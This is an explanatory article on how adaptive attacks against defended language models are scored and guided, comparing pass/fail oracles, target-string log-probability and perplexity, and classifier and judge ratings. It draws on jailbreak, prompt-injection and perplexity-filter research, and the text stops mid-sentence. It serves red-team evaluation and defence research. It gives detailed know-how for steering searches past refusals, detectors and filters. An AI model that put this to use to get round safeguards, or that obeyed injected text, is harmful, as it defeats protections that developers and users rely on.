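# Choosing scoring functions for adversarial search against defended language models: perplexity, classifier scores and binary oracles compared

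## What does a scoring function do in a search against a defended model?

Developers who release a large language model (a program that writes text by predicting it one piece at a time) to the public try to prevent misuse. They train it to refuse some requests, add protective instructions to its prompt, filter its inputs and outputs, or check the actions it can take. A *defended model* is the language model together with all such measures. Researchers test a defended model by sending it one input text after another, by hand or with a program, until one gets past the defenses or the search uses up its *query budget*, the number of calls it may make. Each input text is a *candidate*, and most candidates fail. A *scoring function*, or score, gives every tested candidate a value, including the failures, so that the search can rank them and build on the ones that came closest to succeeding.

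Most of this testing concerns jailbreaks and prompt injections. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a *jailbreak* as an attack by the system's own user meant to get round restrictions on the model's output. A *prompt injection* exploits the way applications paste untrusted text next to instructions from someone more trusted, such as the application's designer. In the indirect form, the attacker plants text in a web page, an email or a calendar entry that the model later reads, rather than prompting the model directly. In a harmless example, a user asks an assistant to summarise an invitation that contains a line telling assistants to add the word "marmalade", and the assistant includes the word in its summary.

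Some attack goals are easier to score than others. Software can check whether an assistant added a word or sent an email, but deciding whether a reply really complies with a forbidden request often takes a judgement call by a person or an automated grader.

### The search loop

An *adaptive attack* is one that its designer builds or tunes against the particular defence under test. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe most such attacks as repetitions of four steps:

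1. Propose: write one or more new candidates.
2. Score: send them to the defended model and give each a value based on what comes back.
3. Select: keep the most promising.
4. Update: change the pool of candidates, or the program that proposes them, and start again.

Suppose an evaluator has told a chatbot never to write the sentence "The kettle is blue" and wants to test how well the instruction holds. Candidate prompt 17 gets a flat refusal, and candidate 18 gets two paragraphs about kettles that don't mention colour, so both fail. If the scoring function ranks 18 above 17, the search will generate variations on 18 next. If it scores them equally, the search has to choose between them at random.

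How much an attack relies on its score depends on how it generates candidates. In Nasr and colleagues' search-based attack, a language model writes new candidates after reading a sample of earlier ones with their scores, and a database keeps the best candidate in each band of length and diversity. In their reinforcement-learning attack, an attacker model gets five tries per session and sees the defended model's output and the score after each. Each session is graded on its best try, and training uses the results of 32 sessions per test case to update the attacker model's weights. A misleading score therefore wastes a round and also trains the attacker in the wrong direction. Gradient-based attacks calculate how small changes to the input would change the score, and use the result to choose the next edit.

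Human attackers run the same loop in their heads. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. After each submission, participants could see the model's reasoning and tool use, which gave them much more information than a single number would.

### The test of success and the score that steers

Besides a score for every round, the evaluator needs a test that decides whether a candidate succeeded. One rule can do both jobs, but it need not. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, keep three things apart:

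- the success criterion that the evaluator really cares about, which may exist only as a written policy and an expert's reading of it;
- the practical test, meaning whatever person or program applies that criterion to actual outputs;
- an "attacker scorer", which some methods use to choose among attempts before the practical test sees them.

Chouldechova and colleagues take their example from an earlier jailbreak method by Huang and colleagues, which sampled 392 responses to each request, used a scorer to pick the most promising one, and ran the success test only on that one. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran a version of the experiment and used the success test to pick the response as well, the success rate was only modestly higher. This comparison favors the scorer, though, because Huang's team had trained it in the same way as the success test, on different data from the same distribution.

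In most searches, the rule that guides the search differs more from the rule that defines success, for practical reasons. A yes-or-no test gives nearly all early candidates the same score, so the search has little to guide it towards better ones. Careful human verdicts are too expensive to collect thousands of times. The search therefore uses a *proxy score*, which is easier to observe than true success or more finely graded, but only partly matches what the evaluator wants. A search that optimises hard enough tends to find candidates that score well on the proxy without succeeding. Nasr and colleagues saw this in their runs, and they checked all their attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely exploited the scoring.

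The success test also produces the figure that papers report. The *attack success rate* is the share of test cases in which the attack succeeds under a stated test and query budget. Chouldechova and colleagues find the name misleading, since it counts goals achieved and not attempts that worked, and so it depends heavily on how many attempts each goal gets. If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *K* independent tries succeeds is

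1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, that comes to 0.98. Huang's method reached a success rate of 0.89 with its 392 responses per request, against 0.31 for a rival attack that got one response per request, and Chouldechova and colleagues reject the comparison as apples to oranges. They also sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, 50 times each at a high randomness setting. At least one response passed as a success for 83% of them, with no search at all. (Some of those requests were not very harmful to begin with, which is another of their complaints.)

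Errors in the success test can also distort the measured success rate. In a worked example from the same paper, two equally vulnerable systems have a true success rate of 0.5, and the test is 80% accurate on both. Because the test's mix of false alarms and misses differs between the systems, their expected measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46.

### Log-probability and perplexity

Some scores come from the defended model's own predictions. Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability based on the preceding tokens. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses the chain rule to calculate the probability of a whole string by multiplying together the probability of each token given the ones before it.

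A *target string* is a fixed text that the search tries to make the model produce. Take "The kettle is blue" again, count each word as one token, and suppose that after some candidate the model gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.8. These are invented numbers. The probability of the string is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.144

Long products of this kind become too small for a computer to store accurately, so software adds logarithms instead. The *log-probability* of the string is the natural logarithm of its probability:

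−0.69 − 0.92 − 0.11 − 0.22 = −1.94

Longer strings nearly always have lower probabilities, simply because there are more numbers to multiply. *Perplexity* corrects for length. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

exp(1.94 / 4) ≈ 1.62

A model that assigned a probability of 1 to every token in a text would have a perplexity of 1. A perplexity of 1.62 represents roughly the same uncertainty as a choice among 1.62 equally likely tokens at each step.

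Jurafsky and Martin use perplexity to compare different models on the same text. A search instead keeps the model and the target string fixed, changes the candidate placed before the string, and prefers the candidate that gives the string the lowest perplexity. Suppose the next candidate raises the second token's probability from 0.4 to 0.45 and changes nothing else. The string's probability rises to 0.162 and its perplexity falls to about 1.58. If the model always writes its most likely token, and another token has a probability of 0.5 in the second position, neither candidate makes the model write the target string. A *binary oracle*, a test that reports only success or failure, returns failure for both, while the perplexity shows a small improvement.

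A better score may not mean a more successful attack. Jurafsky and Martin warn that lower perplexity does not guarantee better performance on a real task, and they recommend confirming any gain with an end-to-end test. They have speech recognition and translation in mind, but the advice applies reasonably well to attacks.

### What the search can see

A search can use perplexity only if it has access to token probabilities. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With access to the model's internals ("white-box"), the attacker has the weights, the internal states and the gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect any output. With access to output probabilities, the attacker sees the model's scores for all possible tokens but not its internals. With access to generated text only, the attacker sees the finished reply or a label, without confidence values.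 Vassilev and colleagues make a similar distinction in the older literature on fooling classifiers, between score-based attacks, which receive confidence values, and decision-based attacks, which receive only the final label.

Scores can come from a *safety classifier* or a *judge model* instead of the defended model's own probabilities. A safety classifier is a model that labels inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe, often with a confidence value. A judge model is a general language model prompted to rate or compare attempts. Both work on ordinary text, so an evaluator can still use them when the defended model's probabilities are unavailable.

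| Access to the defended model | Pass/fail result | Log-probability or perplexity of a target string | Safety-classifier score | Judge model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model internals | Yes | Yes, with gradients | Yes, including any classifier inside the defence | Yes |
| Output probabilities | Yes | Yes, without gradients | Yes, from the evaluator's own classifier; from the defence's classifier only if it returns its confidence | Yes |
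| Generated text only | Yes, if the evaluator can check the outcome | No, except as an estimate from a substitute model | Only from the evaluator's own classifier | Yes |

The condition on pass/fail results in the bottom row is not always met. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which the attacking model received only ordinary answers and could not tell from them whether an injection had survived. The experimenters gave it a separate grading model to interpret the replies, so that it had feedback to adapt to. Access can also differ between the parts of one defended model. For example, when Nasr and colleagues attacked detectors, they fed the detector's confidence back to the search.

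### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The main experiment in *The Attacker Moves Second* is the strongest evidence that a guided search matters. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. Three rely on prompting, three on training the model against known attacks, four on a separate detector, and two on information that the attacker supposedly lacks. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The team argues that such figures usually come from testing with fixed lists of known attacks or generic optimisers running on small budgets. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. They did not limit computing power, because they wanted to know whether the defence could fail, not how much computation that would take.

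Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defenses. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks for assistants that use tools. The search-based attack succeeded 96% of the time on a subset of the same benchmark. Against Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to prevent jailbreaks, the success rate was 100%. One of the detectors did somewhat better, with an attack success rate of 71%.

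MELON, the more instructive exception, runs the model a second time with a dummy request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear in both runs. The search reached 76% success against it when the attacker had no description of the defence, and 95% when the attacker had a full one. That 19-point gain came from knowledge of the defence, so the score does not account for all of the search's success.

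These percentages cannot be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues followed each original paper's procedure where they could, so the benchmarks, underlying models and attacks vary, and they say the figures are not necessarily comparable across defences. The underlying model alone makes a large difference. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases, depending on the defence, compared with 75% with no added defence. The human results also depend on the denominator. Participants as a group beat every scenario in the competition, but only 0.4% of individual submissions worked in the MELON challenge on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on.

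The study also left out designs in which the model plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack would have been bound to fail in most of the scenarios. A later test also suggests that defences built into the surrounding system can hold. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker spent hundreds of rounds attacking nine configurations that were guarding secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, but a filter in ordinary application code, which checked replies before the user saw them, let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. Code can presumably detect a known secret more reliably than harmful advice, so the result may not extend to jailbreaks.

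It is unclear how much the scoring functions contributed to the attacks' success against the 12 defences, because the attack method, computing budget, attacker's knowledge and score all changed between the original evaluations and the new ones. The scores also varied with the target. Against Circuit Breakers, a training defence, and one of the prompting defences, the reinforcement-learning attack combined the perplexity of a target string with a classifier's safety score. Against StruQ, another training defence, it used perplexity alone. The search-based attack used written feedback and a rating from 1 to 10 from a separate language model. Nasr and colleagues tried two versions of the evolutionary algorithm that stores and selects candidates and doubt that the choice has much effect, but they report no such comparison between scores.

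## Why does a pass/fail score turn guided search into random search?

The simplest score for a search is the success test itself. It needs no extra model, and it leaves no gap between the score and the success test for the search to exploit. Nasr and colleagues considered it for their search-based attack and rejected it. They write in an appendix that a binary score gives the algorithm no way to measure progress or improve on promising candidates, "essentially turning the problem into a random search". They give this as a reason for using a 1-to-10 rating instead, but report no run with a pass/fail score.

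The argument that a pass/fail score turns guided search into random search is sound when success is rare, but it weakens as success becomes more common. The experiments that have trained attackers on pass/fail results found a much smaller penalty than one would expect from random search.

### Choosing among equal failures

In an example with invented numbers, one round of a search against the chatbot that must never write "The kettle is blue" has four candidates. Their hidden chances of making the model write the sentence are 0.001, 0.002, 0.004 and 0.013, an average of 0.005. The evaluator sends each candidate once, and all four fail, which happens about 98% of the time. The binary oracle gives all four the same score, so the search has to choose at random which one to vary next. On average, the chosen candidate has a 0.005 chance of success, the same as before the four queries. A score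 that ranked the four correctly would have led the search to the candidate with a 0.013 chance.

The general rule comes from evolutionary genetics, where Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, worked out how selection changes the average of a trait. In the form used by Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, the change from one generation to the next is

Δ*E*(*z*) = Cov(*w*, *z*) + *E*(*w* Δ*z*)

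For a search, let *z* be a candidate's hidden chance of success. The weight *w* is the number of variations the search makes of that candidate, divided by the average number per candidate, and Δ*z* is the change in *z* from a candidate to its variations. The first term, the covariance of *w* and *z*, is the gain from selection. The second term, which Gardner calls transmission, covers all other changes between a candidate and its variations.

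If the search picks the best of the four kettle candidates, the weights are 0, 0, 0 and 4, and the covariance is 0.013 − 0.005 = 0.008. If it picks at random, every candidate has an expected weight of 1, and a constant has zero covariance with anything, so the expected gain from selection is zero. A lucky pick can still raise the average in a single round, but lucky and unlucky picks average out over many rounds.

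Price saw that the equation applies outside genetics and gave a college course as an example. If a student's chance of passing depends on IQ, the covariance gives the difference in average IQ between the students who start the course and those who finish it. If everybody passes, or everybody has the same chance of passing, there is no difference.

Gardner stresses that the equation is an identity, true by definition, and predicts nothing about a particular population, which is why some critics call it empty. It is still useful here because it separates what the score contributes (the first term) from what the proposals contribute (the second). When a binary oracle returns only failures, the first term is zero and only the second remains. The search will still improve if the program that writes new candidates tends to improve on the old ones.

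Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, applied the equation to evolutionary algorithms and made this distinction exact. Pick any level of quality. The share of new candidates above that level is the sum of three parts:

- the share that random search would produce;
- a "search bias", which is the average advantage of the proposal method over random search;
- a selection part, which depends on how strongly a parent's fitness predicts the advantage of its offspring, multiplied by the variance of fitness among the parents.

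When all the scores are equal, the variance is zero and the third part disappears, but the search bias can remain. A language model that writes fluent, relevant prompts has a large advantage over a program that generates random characters, even if neither receives a score. So for pass/fail scoring, "random search" means search without selection, and it can be very good or very bad depending on where the candidates come from.

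Altenberg's result also shows that varied scores can guide a search only if a parent's score helps predict its offspring's scores. If a program gave each candidate a random number from 1 to 10, the scores would vary a lot, but the selection part would again be zero because a parent's score would not predict its offspring's. His extreme case is a needle in a haystack, where one string has high fitness and all the others have the same low fitness. Even a search that has already found the high-fitness string gains little by recombining it with other strings, because the offspring most likely have low fitness.

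In practice, a graded score can also fail to separate candidates. Nasr and colleagues used a score built from two perplexities to attack Data Sentinel, a defence that checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading suspect text. The early candidates all scored about equally low. Midway through training, the attacker found a few that partly worked and quickly refined them into a full success, so the attack's score jumped. Against other defences, it rose more smoothly. Selection depends on score differences among the current candidates, which a finely graded scale doesn't guarantee.

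### What one answer is worth

If every try has the same chance of success *p* and the tries are independent, a search without selection needs 1/*p* tries on average. The first try uses one query, and with probability 1 − *p* the search is then back where it started, so the expected number of tries *T* satisfies *T* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*T*, which gives *T* = 1/*p*. The actual number varies widely between searches. With *p* = 0.001, the average is 1,000 tries, but 37% of searches will have found nothing by then, and a 95% chance of success takes about 3,000 tries.

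A guessing game shows how much a graded answer can shorten a search. A program picks a random string of ten letters, and a player has to guess it. If the program answers only "right" or "wrong", a player who never repeats a guess may have to try all 26^10 (about 1.4 × 10^14) possible strings, which would take about four and a half years at a million guesses a second. If the program instead reports how many letters are in the right position, the player can start with any string and change one letter at a time. The count goes up when the new letter is right and down when the old one was. With ten positions and 26 possible letters for each, this takes at most about 260 guesses, and around half that on average.

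Information theory puts a number on the difference. The average information in a yes-or-no answer, in bits, is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

A pass/fail answer carries at most one bit of information, when both answers are equally likely. At *p* = 0.001 it carries about 0.011 bits, because the player can nearly always predict the answer, so it takes about 88 answers to add up to one bit. A rating from 1 to 10 can carry up to 3.3 bits. These figures are upper limits, and they measure how unpredictable an answer is, not how useful. The random ratings in the earlier example carry the full 3.3 bits even though they are entirely noise.

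The game exaggerates the advantage of graded scores in two ways. First, each letter adds to the count independently, so there is always a single change that improves the guess. Nasr and colleagues warn that small changes in a prompt's wording, by contrast, can shift a model's behaviour a lot, and unpredictably. Second, the game has only one right answer, whereas a huge number of different texts may get past a given defence. The length of a pass/fail search depends on the share of proposals that succeed, not on the total number of possible texts. If one string in a thousand won the game, a player without hints would need about 1,000 guesses.

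### Random search as an attack in its own right

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, showed how far an attacker can get with random search. Their method makes random changes to the characters of a request, such as odd capitalisation, sends the result, and has a grader check the reply. It repeats this until the grader reports a success or the budget runs out, without using earlier failures to choose the next change. The models tested are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the method remains the natural baseline for a guided search.

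The team used 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and drew up to 10,000 samples for each. The attack success rate reached 89% on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where a single plain request had worked 0.6% of the time. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate was already 41% after 100 samples. Running 100 samples per request on GPT-4o cost $9 in total.

With random changes to the request, the success rate on GPT-4o after 500 samples was 56%, about 22 times the rate from sending the plain request repeatedly. Both versions use pass/fail results only to decide when to stop, so the whole difference comes from the proposals, which makes this an example of Altenberg's search bias without selection.

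Against a model trained with Circuit Breakers, the unguided Best-of-N attack succeeded on 52% of requests, while Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attack, guided by a graded score, succeeded on 100%. The score can't be credited with the whole 48-point gap because the attacks also differed in other ways. The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model that wrote new text instead of scrambling characters, it had access to the method section of the defence's paper, and training kept updating its weights.

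Best-of-N results also contain a trap for anyone who reads progress into a rising curve. Hughes and colleagues plotted the success rate against the number of samples *N* and found that it rose steadily over several orders of magnitude. It roughly fitted a power law,

−log(ASR) = *a* *N*^(−*b*)

where ASR is the attack success rate and *a* and *b* are constants fitted for each model. From the first 1,000 samples they could predict the final rate with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. A curve like that can look as if the search is learning, but no learning takes place. It comes from averaging over requests of different difficulty. Suppose a third of the test cases have a success chance of 0.1 per try, a third 0.001 and a third 0.00001. The expected share broken is 22% after 10 tries, 37% after 100, 55% after 1,000 and 70% after 10,000. If all the cases had the same average chance instead,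 the share would already be 97% after 100 tries.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) notes that averaging was already known to produce power laws, but in its own experiments the success rate doesn't follow a clean one. Other researchers had reported that the curve speeds up at very large *N*, and *Escaping Alignment* suggests that this may come from the limited size of the datasets. That makes some sense, since any finite benchmark has a hardest request, and once only that one is left, the remaining failures shrink exponentially. Extrapolating a best-of-N curve far beyond the data therefore seems risky.

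An evaluator who has stored a set of random tries doesn't need to fit a curve to get the baseline for smaller budgets. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) gives the exact formula. If *k* of *M* stored tries succeeded, the chance that a random selection of *N* of them includes at least one success is

1 − C(*M* − *k*, *N*) / C(*M*, *N*)

where C(*M*, *N*) is the number of ways to choose *N* items out of *M*. With 2 successes in 100 tries, a budget of 10 has a 19% chance of success. *Depth, Not Breadth* adds a condition that is easy to miss: the tries have to be genuinely different. Either the changes to the prompt or the defended model's behaviour must be random. Sending the same text 1,000 times to a system that always gives the same reply amounts to one try.

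Repeated tries also make a false success more likely. A grader that wrongly reports success once in 1,000 failures will almost certainly do so within 10,000 tries, and the search stops there. Hughes and colleagues added extra stopping rules to reduce these errors and checked every flagged reply by hand. For some models, the replies they reclassified as failures created a false plateau in the curve, because the search had already stopped at them.

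Even a genuine success may be only weak evidence that a candidate prompt is good. When the team resent successful prompts, the prompts worked only about 20% of the time.

### Getting a graded score from pass/fail results

An evaluator can turn a pass/fail result into a graded score by sending the same candidate many times and measuring the share of attempts that succeed. This works because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a candidate that fails once can succeed the next time.

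The trouble is the cost. To tell two success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ apart with the usual statistical standards (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), each candidate needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

samples. For rates of 1% and 2%, that is about 2,300 samples per candidate. By then the weaker candidate will have succeeded about 23 times. If the evaluator only wanted to know whether the defence can fail, the answer came after 100 tries or so, and the other 2,200 were unnecessary. Repetition makes more sense when the aim is a candidate that works reliably. Telling a 20% candidate from a 40% one takes about 80 samples each.

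A search doesn't need that much certainty, however, because it can act on weak evidence and correct mistakes later. After 100 samples each, the 2% candidate will be ahead of the 1% candidate in about 61% of cases, level in 21% and behind in 18%, so keeping the one with more successes is better than choosing at random. But this comparison uses 200 queries, a quarter of an 800-query budget, to make one choice that is only slightly better than random.

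The other option is to test each candidate on many tasks. If the evaluator has 100 forbidden sentences instead of one, it can score an opening paragraph by how many of them the chatbot writes. If 20 of them are fairly easy, with a 30% chance each, a typical paragraph scores around 6, and a better one that raises the chance to 40% scores around 8. The score still varies by about 2 from run to run, so it is a noisy guide, but on average it rises as the paragraphs improve.

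The score can guide the search here because some sentences are easier than others. If all 100 sentences had a success chance of 0.001, about 90% of candidates would score zero, and the search would again be close to random. Even with mixed difficulty, the 80 hard sentences contribute almost nothing to the score, so the search improves on the easy ones, and that improvement may or may not carry over to the hard ones.

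Whether a pass/fail score is good enough depends mostly on how many tries succeed in each round. The table shows what changes as success gets rarer, using a round of 32 tries, the number of sessions per test case in Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attack.

| Chance of success per try | Average tries to first success | Information per answer (bits) | Chance that 32 tries include a success | Samples per candidate to tell it from one twice as good |
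|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 | 0.88 | over 99.9% | 40 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.47 | 97% | 200 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.08 | 28% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.01 | 3% | 23,500 |

As a rough guide, a round that averages three successes will contain at least one about 95% of the time, so nearly every round has a successful candidate to guide the search. If only 0.1% of tries succeed, each round would need 3,000 tries to reach that average.

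By this measure, some of the targets in *The Attacker Moves Second* were easy enough to attack with a pass/fail score. Successful runs of the search-based attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro without an added defence needed a median of 13 queries to find their first working candidate. A rating from 1 to 10 can't guide a search much in 13 queries, and the same candidate-writing model with a binary oracle might have done about as well. On GPT-5 Mini protected by MELON, the median was 110, which leaves more room for guidance. Even so, most searches levelled off after 100 to 200 of their 800 queries. Nasr and colleagues suspect that extra queries would help more in parallel runs than in longer ones, which gives little reason to think the rating was still guiding the search well at that stage.

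Pass/fail results become more useful after a search's first success, because the search can then try to improve something else while checking that the attack still works. In the human competition, a winning entry earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens it used, so participants shortened a working text and tested each shorter version. Attacks that use only an image classifier's output labels work similarly, as the later discussion of hidden scores explains.

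### Sparse rewards in reinforcement learning

Attackers trained by reinforcement learning provide the most direct evidence of how much a pass/fail score hinders search. Such an attacker tries something, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high one. A *sparse* reward is zero on nearly every try, while a *dense* reward differs between most tries, including failures.

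Flat scores stall training just as they stall selection. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the attacker write a group of candidates for the same task and compares each reward *R* with the rest of the group:

advantage = (*R* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes candidates with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If every candidate fails, every reward equals the mean, so the attacker learns nothing from that group. But with one success and 31 failures, the success has an advantage of about 5.6 and each failure about −0.18, so training strongly favours the candidate that worked. This helps explain how an attacker can learn from pass/fail results if it occasionally succeeds by chance.

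In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) regard sparse rewards as the main obstacle to training prompt-injection attackers. A typical goal is to make an assistant call a particular tool with exactly the right details, and a near miss counts as a failure. Their attacker had 260 queries for each pair of user task and injection goal. If only one random candidate in 1,000 worked, 77% of such runs would use up their queries without success. The researchers therefore added a second model that compares each new candidate with the best one so far, even when both have failed. The resulting attack succeeded in 58% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.5% on GPT-5 Nano, compared with 23.6% and 1.6% for the best fixed template. Because a fixed template doesn't search, these gaps don't isolate the effect of the reward.

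Other experiments do isolate it, by changing the reward and keeping the rest of the attack the same. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) trained an attacker to choose among ways of refining a prompt and tested it on Qwen3-8B, an open model. The attack success rate was 96% with the paper's own graded reward, 88% with a judge model's rating from 0 to 10, and 82% with a pass/fail reward. Choosing the refinements at random, with no learning, gave 64%.

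The pass/fail attacker did 18 points better than random choice, so a binary score did not reduce the search to a random one here. It did 6 points worse than the attacker with the judge's rating and 14 points worse than the one with the paper's reward, so graded feedback helped. Random choice's 64% success rate explains both results, because when random choices succeed that often, a pass/fail attacker sees plenty of successes to learn from. The experiment covers only one target model.

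*David vs. Goliath* (2026) tested attackers that try to make another AI agent misuse its tools. The reward combined a pass/fail check of whether the agent made the intended tool calls with a judge model's rating of the attack strategy's coherence, and it scaled the total down for refusals and gibberish. Without the judge's rating, every failed attempt got a reward of zero, but the attacker still learned enough from its successes to reach a 58.5% success rate on the hardest held-out cases, compared with 67.0% with the rating.

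The result of the third experiment depended on the target model. Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (*A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, 2026) trained an attacker that picks one of five ways to rewrite a prompt template, such as shortening or rephrasing it. The dense reward was the similarity between the target model's reply and a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sparse reward was 1 if that similarity exceeded 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The table gives the attack success rates on four small open models.

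| Target model | Unmodified request | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.8% | 32.4% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% | 31.4% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.3% | 63.1% | 46.4% |
| Tiny-aya | 38.8% | 59.2% | 49.4% |

The dense reward did slightly better on the two Llama models, with overlapping confidence intervals. The sparse reward did clearly better on the other two, by 17 and 10 points. Mohammedalamen and colleagues hypothesize that sparse rewards do worse against models that refuse more often, because successes are too rare to learn from, and that dense rewards can mislead the attacker when similarity is a poor proxy for success. The first column only partly supports this hypothesis, because Qwen3 4B complied with fewer unmodified requests than Llama 3.2 3B did, yet the sparse reward had its largest advantage on Qwen3 4B.

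The second half of their explanation seems more convincing, because of how they measured success. An attack counted as successful if the similarity was at least 0.7 and the reply contained no refusal words. The sparse reward is therefore almost the same rule as the success test, while the dense reward also pays for raising the similarity from 0.4 to 0.5, which wins nothing. The attacker also started from a stock of hand-written jailbreak templates, so successes were probably never very rare. Under those conditions, a pass/fail score has little to lose from being coarse and something to gain from being accurate. (The reference answers came from a model without safety training, but some may still be refusals, which the team says can inflate the success rates.)

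The results changed when Mohammedalamen and colleagues added safety classifiers that checked both the prompt and the reply. The dense reward then did better in every combination of target model and classifier, including those with Qwen3 4B and Tiny-aya. An attack now had to pass both checks as well as get the model to comply, which should make successes rarer. According to the flat-landscape argument, a pass/fail score will fall behind when successes are rare.

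## How does the likelihood of a target string guide a search?

The probability of a target string distinguishes between failed candidates, which all get the same value under a pass/fail score. The evaluator needs only one call to the defended model to get this probability. How well it tracks success depends on the goal.

### Scoring text that the model never wrote

An evaluator can find the probability of "The kettle is blue" without waiting for the chatbot to write it. They paste the sentence after the candidate, where the reply would go, run the model once over the whole text, and read off the probability of each target token in turn. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) multiply these probabilities, and their search minimises the negative logarithm of the product, which they call the *loss*.

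Every factor after the first is a token's probability given that the model has already written the earlier target tokens. The factor for "blue" is its probability after "The kettle is", even if the model would have started its reply with "I can't". The table gives invented numbers for three candidates. For each, the model's most likely first token is "I", the start of a refusal, with a probability above 0.9.

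| Candidate | "The" | "kettle" | "is" | "blue" | Probability of the string | Log-probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.00027 | −8.2 | 7.8 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0054 | −5.2 | 3.7 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.00089 | −7.0 | 5.8 |

The target string is 20 times as likely after candidate B as after A, but if the model always writes its most likely token, all three candidates get a refusal. Candidate C's improvement over A comes entirely from the last three tokens, so the model is more likely to finish the target string once it has started, but no more likely to start it.

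If the model instead picks its tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, the probability of the target string is the chance that a reply begins with it. If success means that the reply begins with the string, the score directly gives the candidate's chance of success. An evaluator with a binary oracle could only estimate that chance by sending the same candidate repeatedly. Candidate A would need about 3,700 tries on average to succeed once and candidate B about 185, but one log-probability call for each is enough to tell them apart.

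Likelihood gives a weaker guarantee for a model that always writes its most likely token. A product of probabilities can't be larger than any of its factors, so if the whole string has a probability above 0.5, every token in it does too. Each token is then the model's top choice, and the model writes the string. If the string's probability is 0.5 or lower, the model may or may not write it.

### When log-probability and perplexity disagree

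For a single fixed target, total log-probability and perplexity rank candidates in the same order. If *L* is the total log-probability and *n* the number of tokens, perplexity is exp(−*L*/*n*). With *n* fixed, perplexity falls whenever *L* rises, so both measures put the kettle candidates in the order B, C, A.

Total log-probability and perplexity can rank targets differently when the targets differ in length. The kettle sentence in an earlier example had a log-probability of −1.94 and a perplexity of 1.62. Suppose a 12-token target has a log-probability of −3.0. Its perplexity is exp(0.25), or about 1.28, so it is more predictable per token, but the model is less likely to produce the whole string. An evaluator who wants to know which of several exact strings the model is most likely to produce should therefore use the total log-probability.

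Averaging over requests causes the same trouble. Here two candidates face two targets, one of 4 tokens and one of 20:

| Candidate | Log-probability, 4-token target | Log-probability, 20-token target | Sum of log-probabilities | Mean perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | −4 | −10 | −14 | 2.18 |
| E | −2 | −13 | −15 | 1.78 |

D has the better sum, but E has the better mean perplexity. The two scores can still rank candidates differently when the targets have equal lengths, because perplexity is an exponential and one very unlikely target can dominate the mean. With two 4-token targets, log-probabilities of −1 and −6.4 have a better sum than −4 and −4 but a worse mean perplexity (3.1 against 2.7).

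Target length matters for a *universal* attack, a single text meant to work on many requests. Zou and colleagues add up the losses for all the requests. Each target phrase repeats its request, so the phrases vary in length, and longer ones usually add more to the sum. Zou and colleagues also found it better to start with one request and add the next only once the text worked on the earlier ones.

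### The perplexity of the attacker's own text

Some defences also use perplexity, but they measure it on the candidate prompt and block the prompt if the value is too high, since gibberish is hard to predict. A search instead looks for a candidate that gives the *target string* low perplexity. In a paper, "low perplexity" may therefore refer to either the candidate or the target string.

Alon and Kamfonas proposed detecting attacks this way in 2023. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the idea on five small open models in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023). They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in a benchmark of harmful requests, so none of these requests would trigger the filter. At most 1% of the prompts from Zou's attack, which end in strings of unrelated tokens, got through. A stricter version that checked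 text in windows of ten tokens also flagged about one in ten ordinary user instructions, which Jain and colleagues considered too high a rate for a filter that simply drops whatever it flags.

Both perplexities appear in the same formula when the attacker tries to get round the filter. Jain and colleagues gave the search a combined loss,

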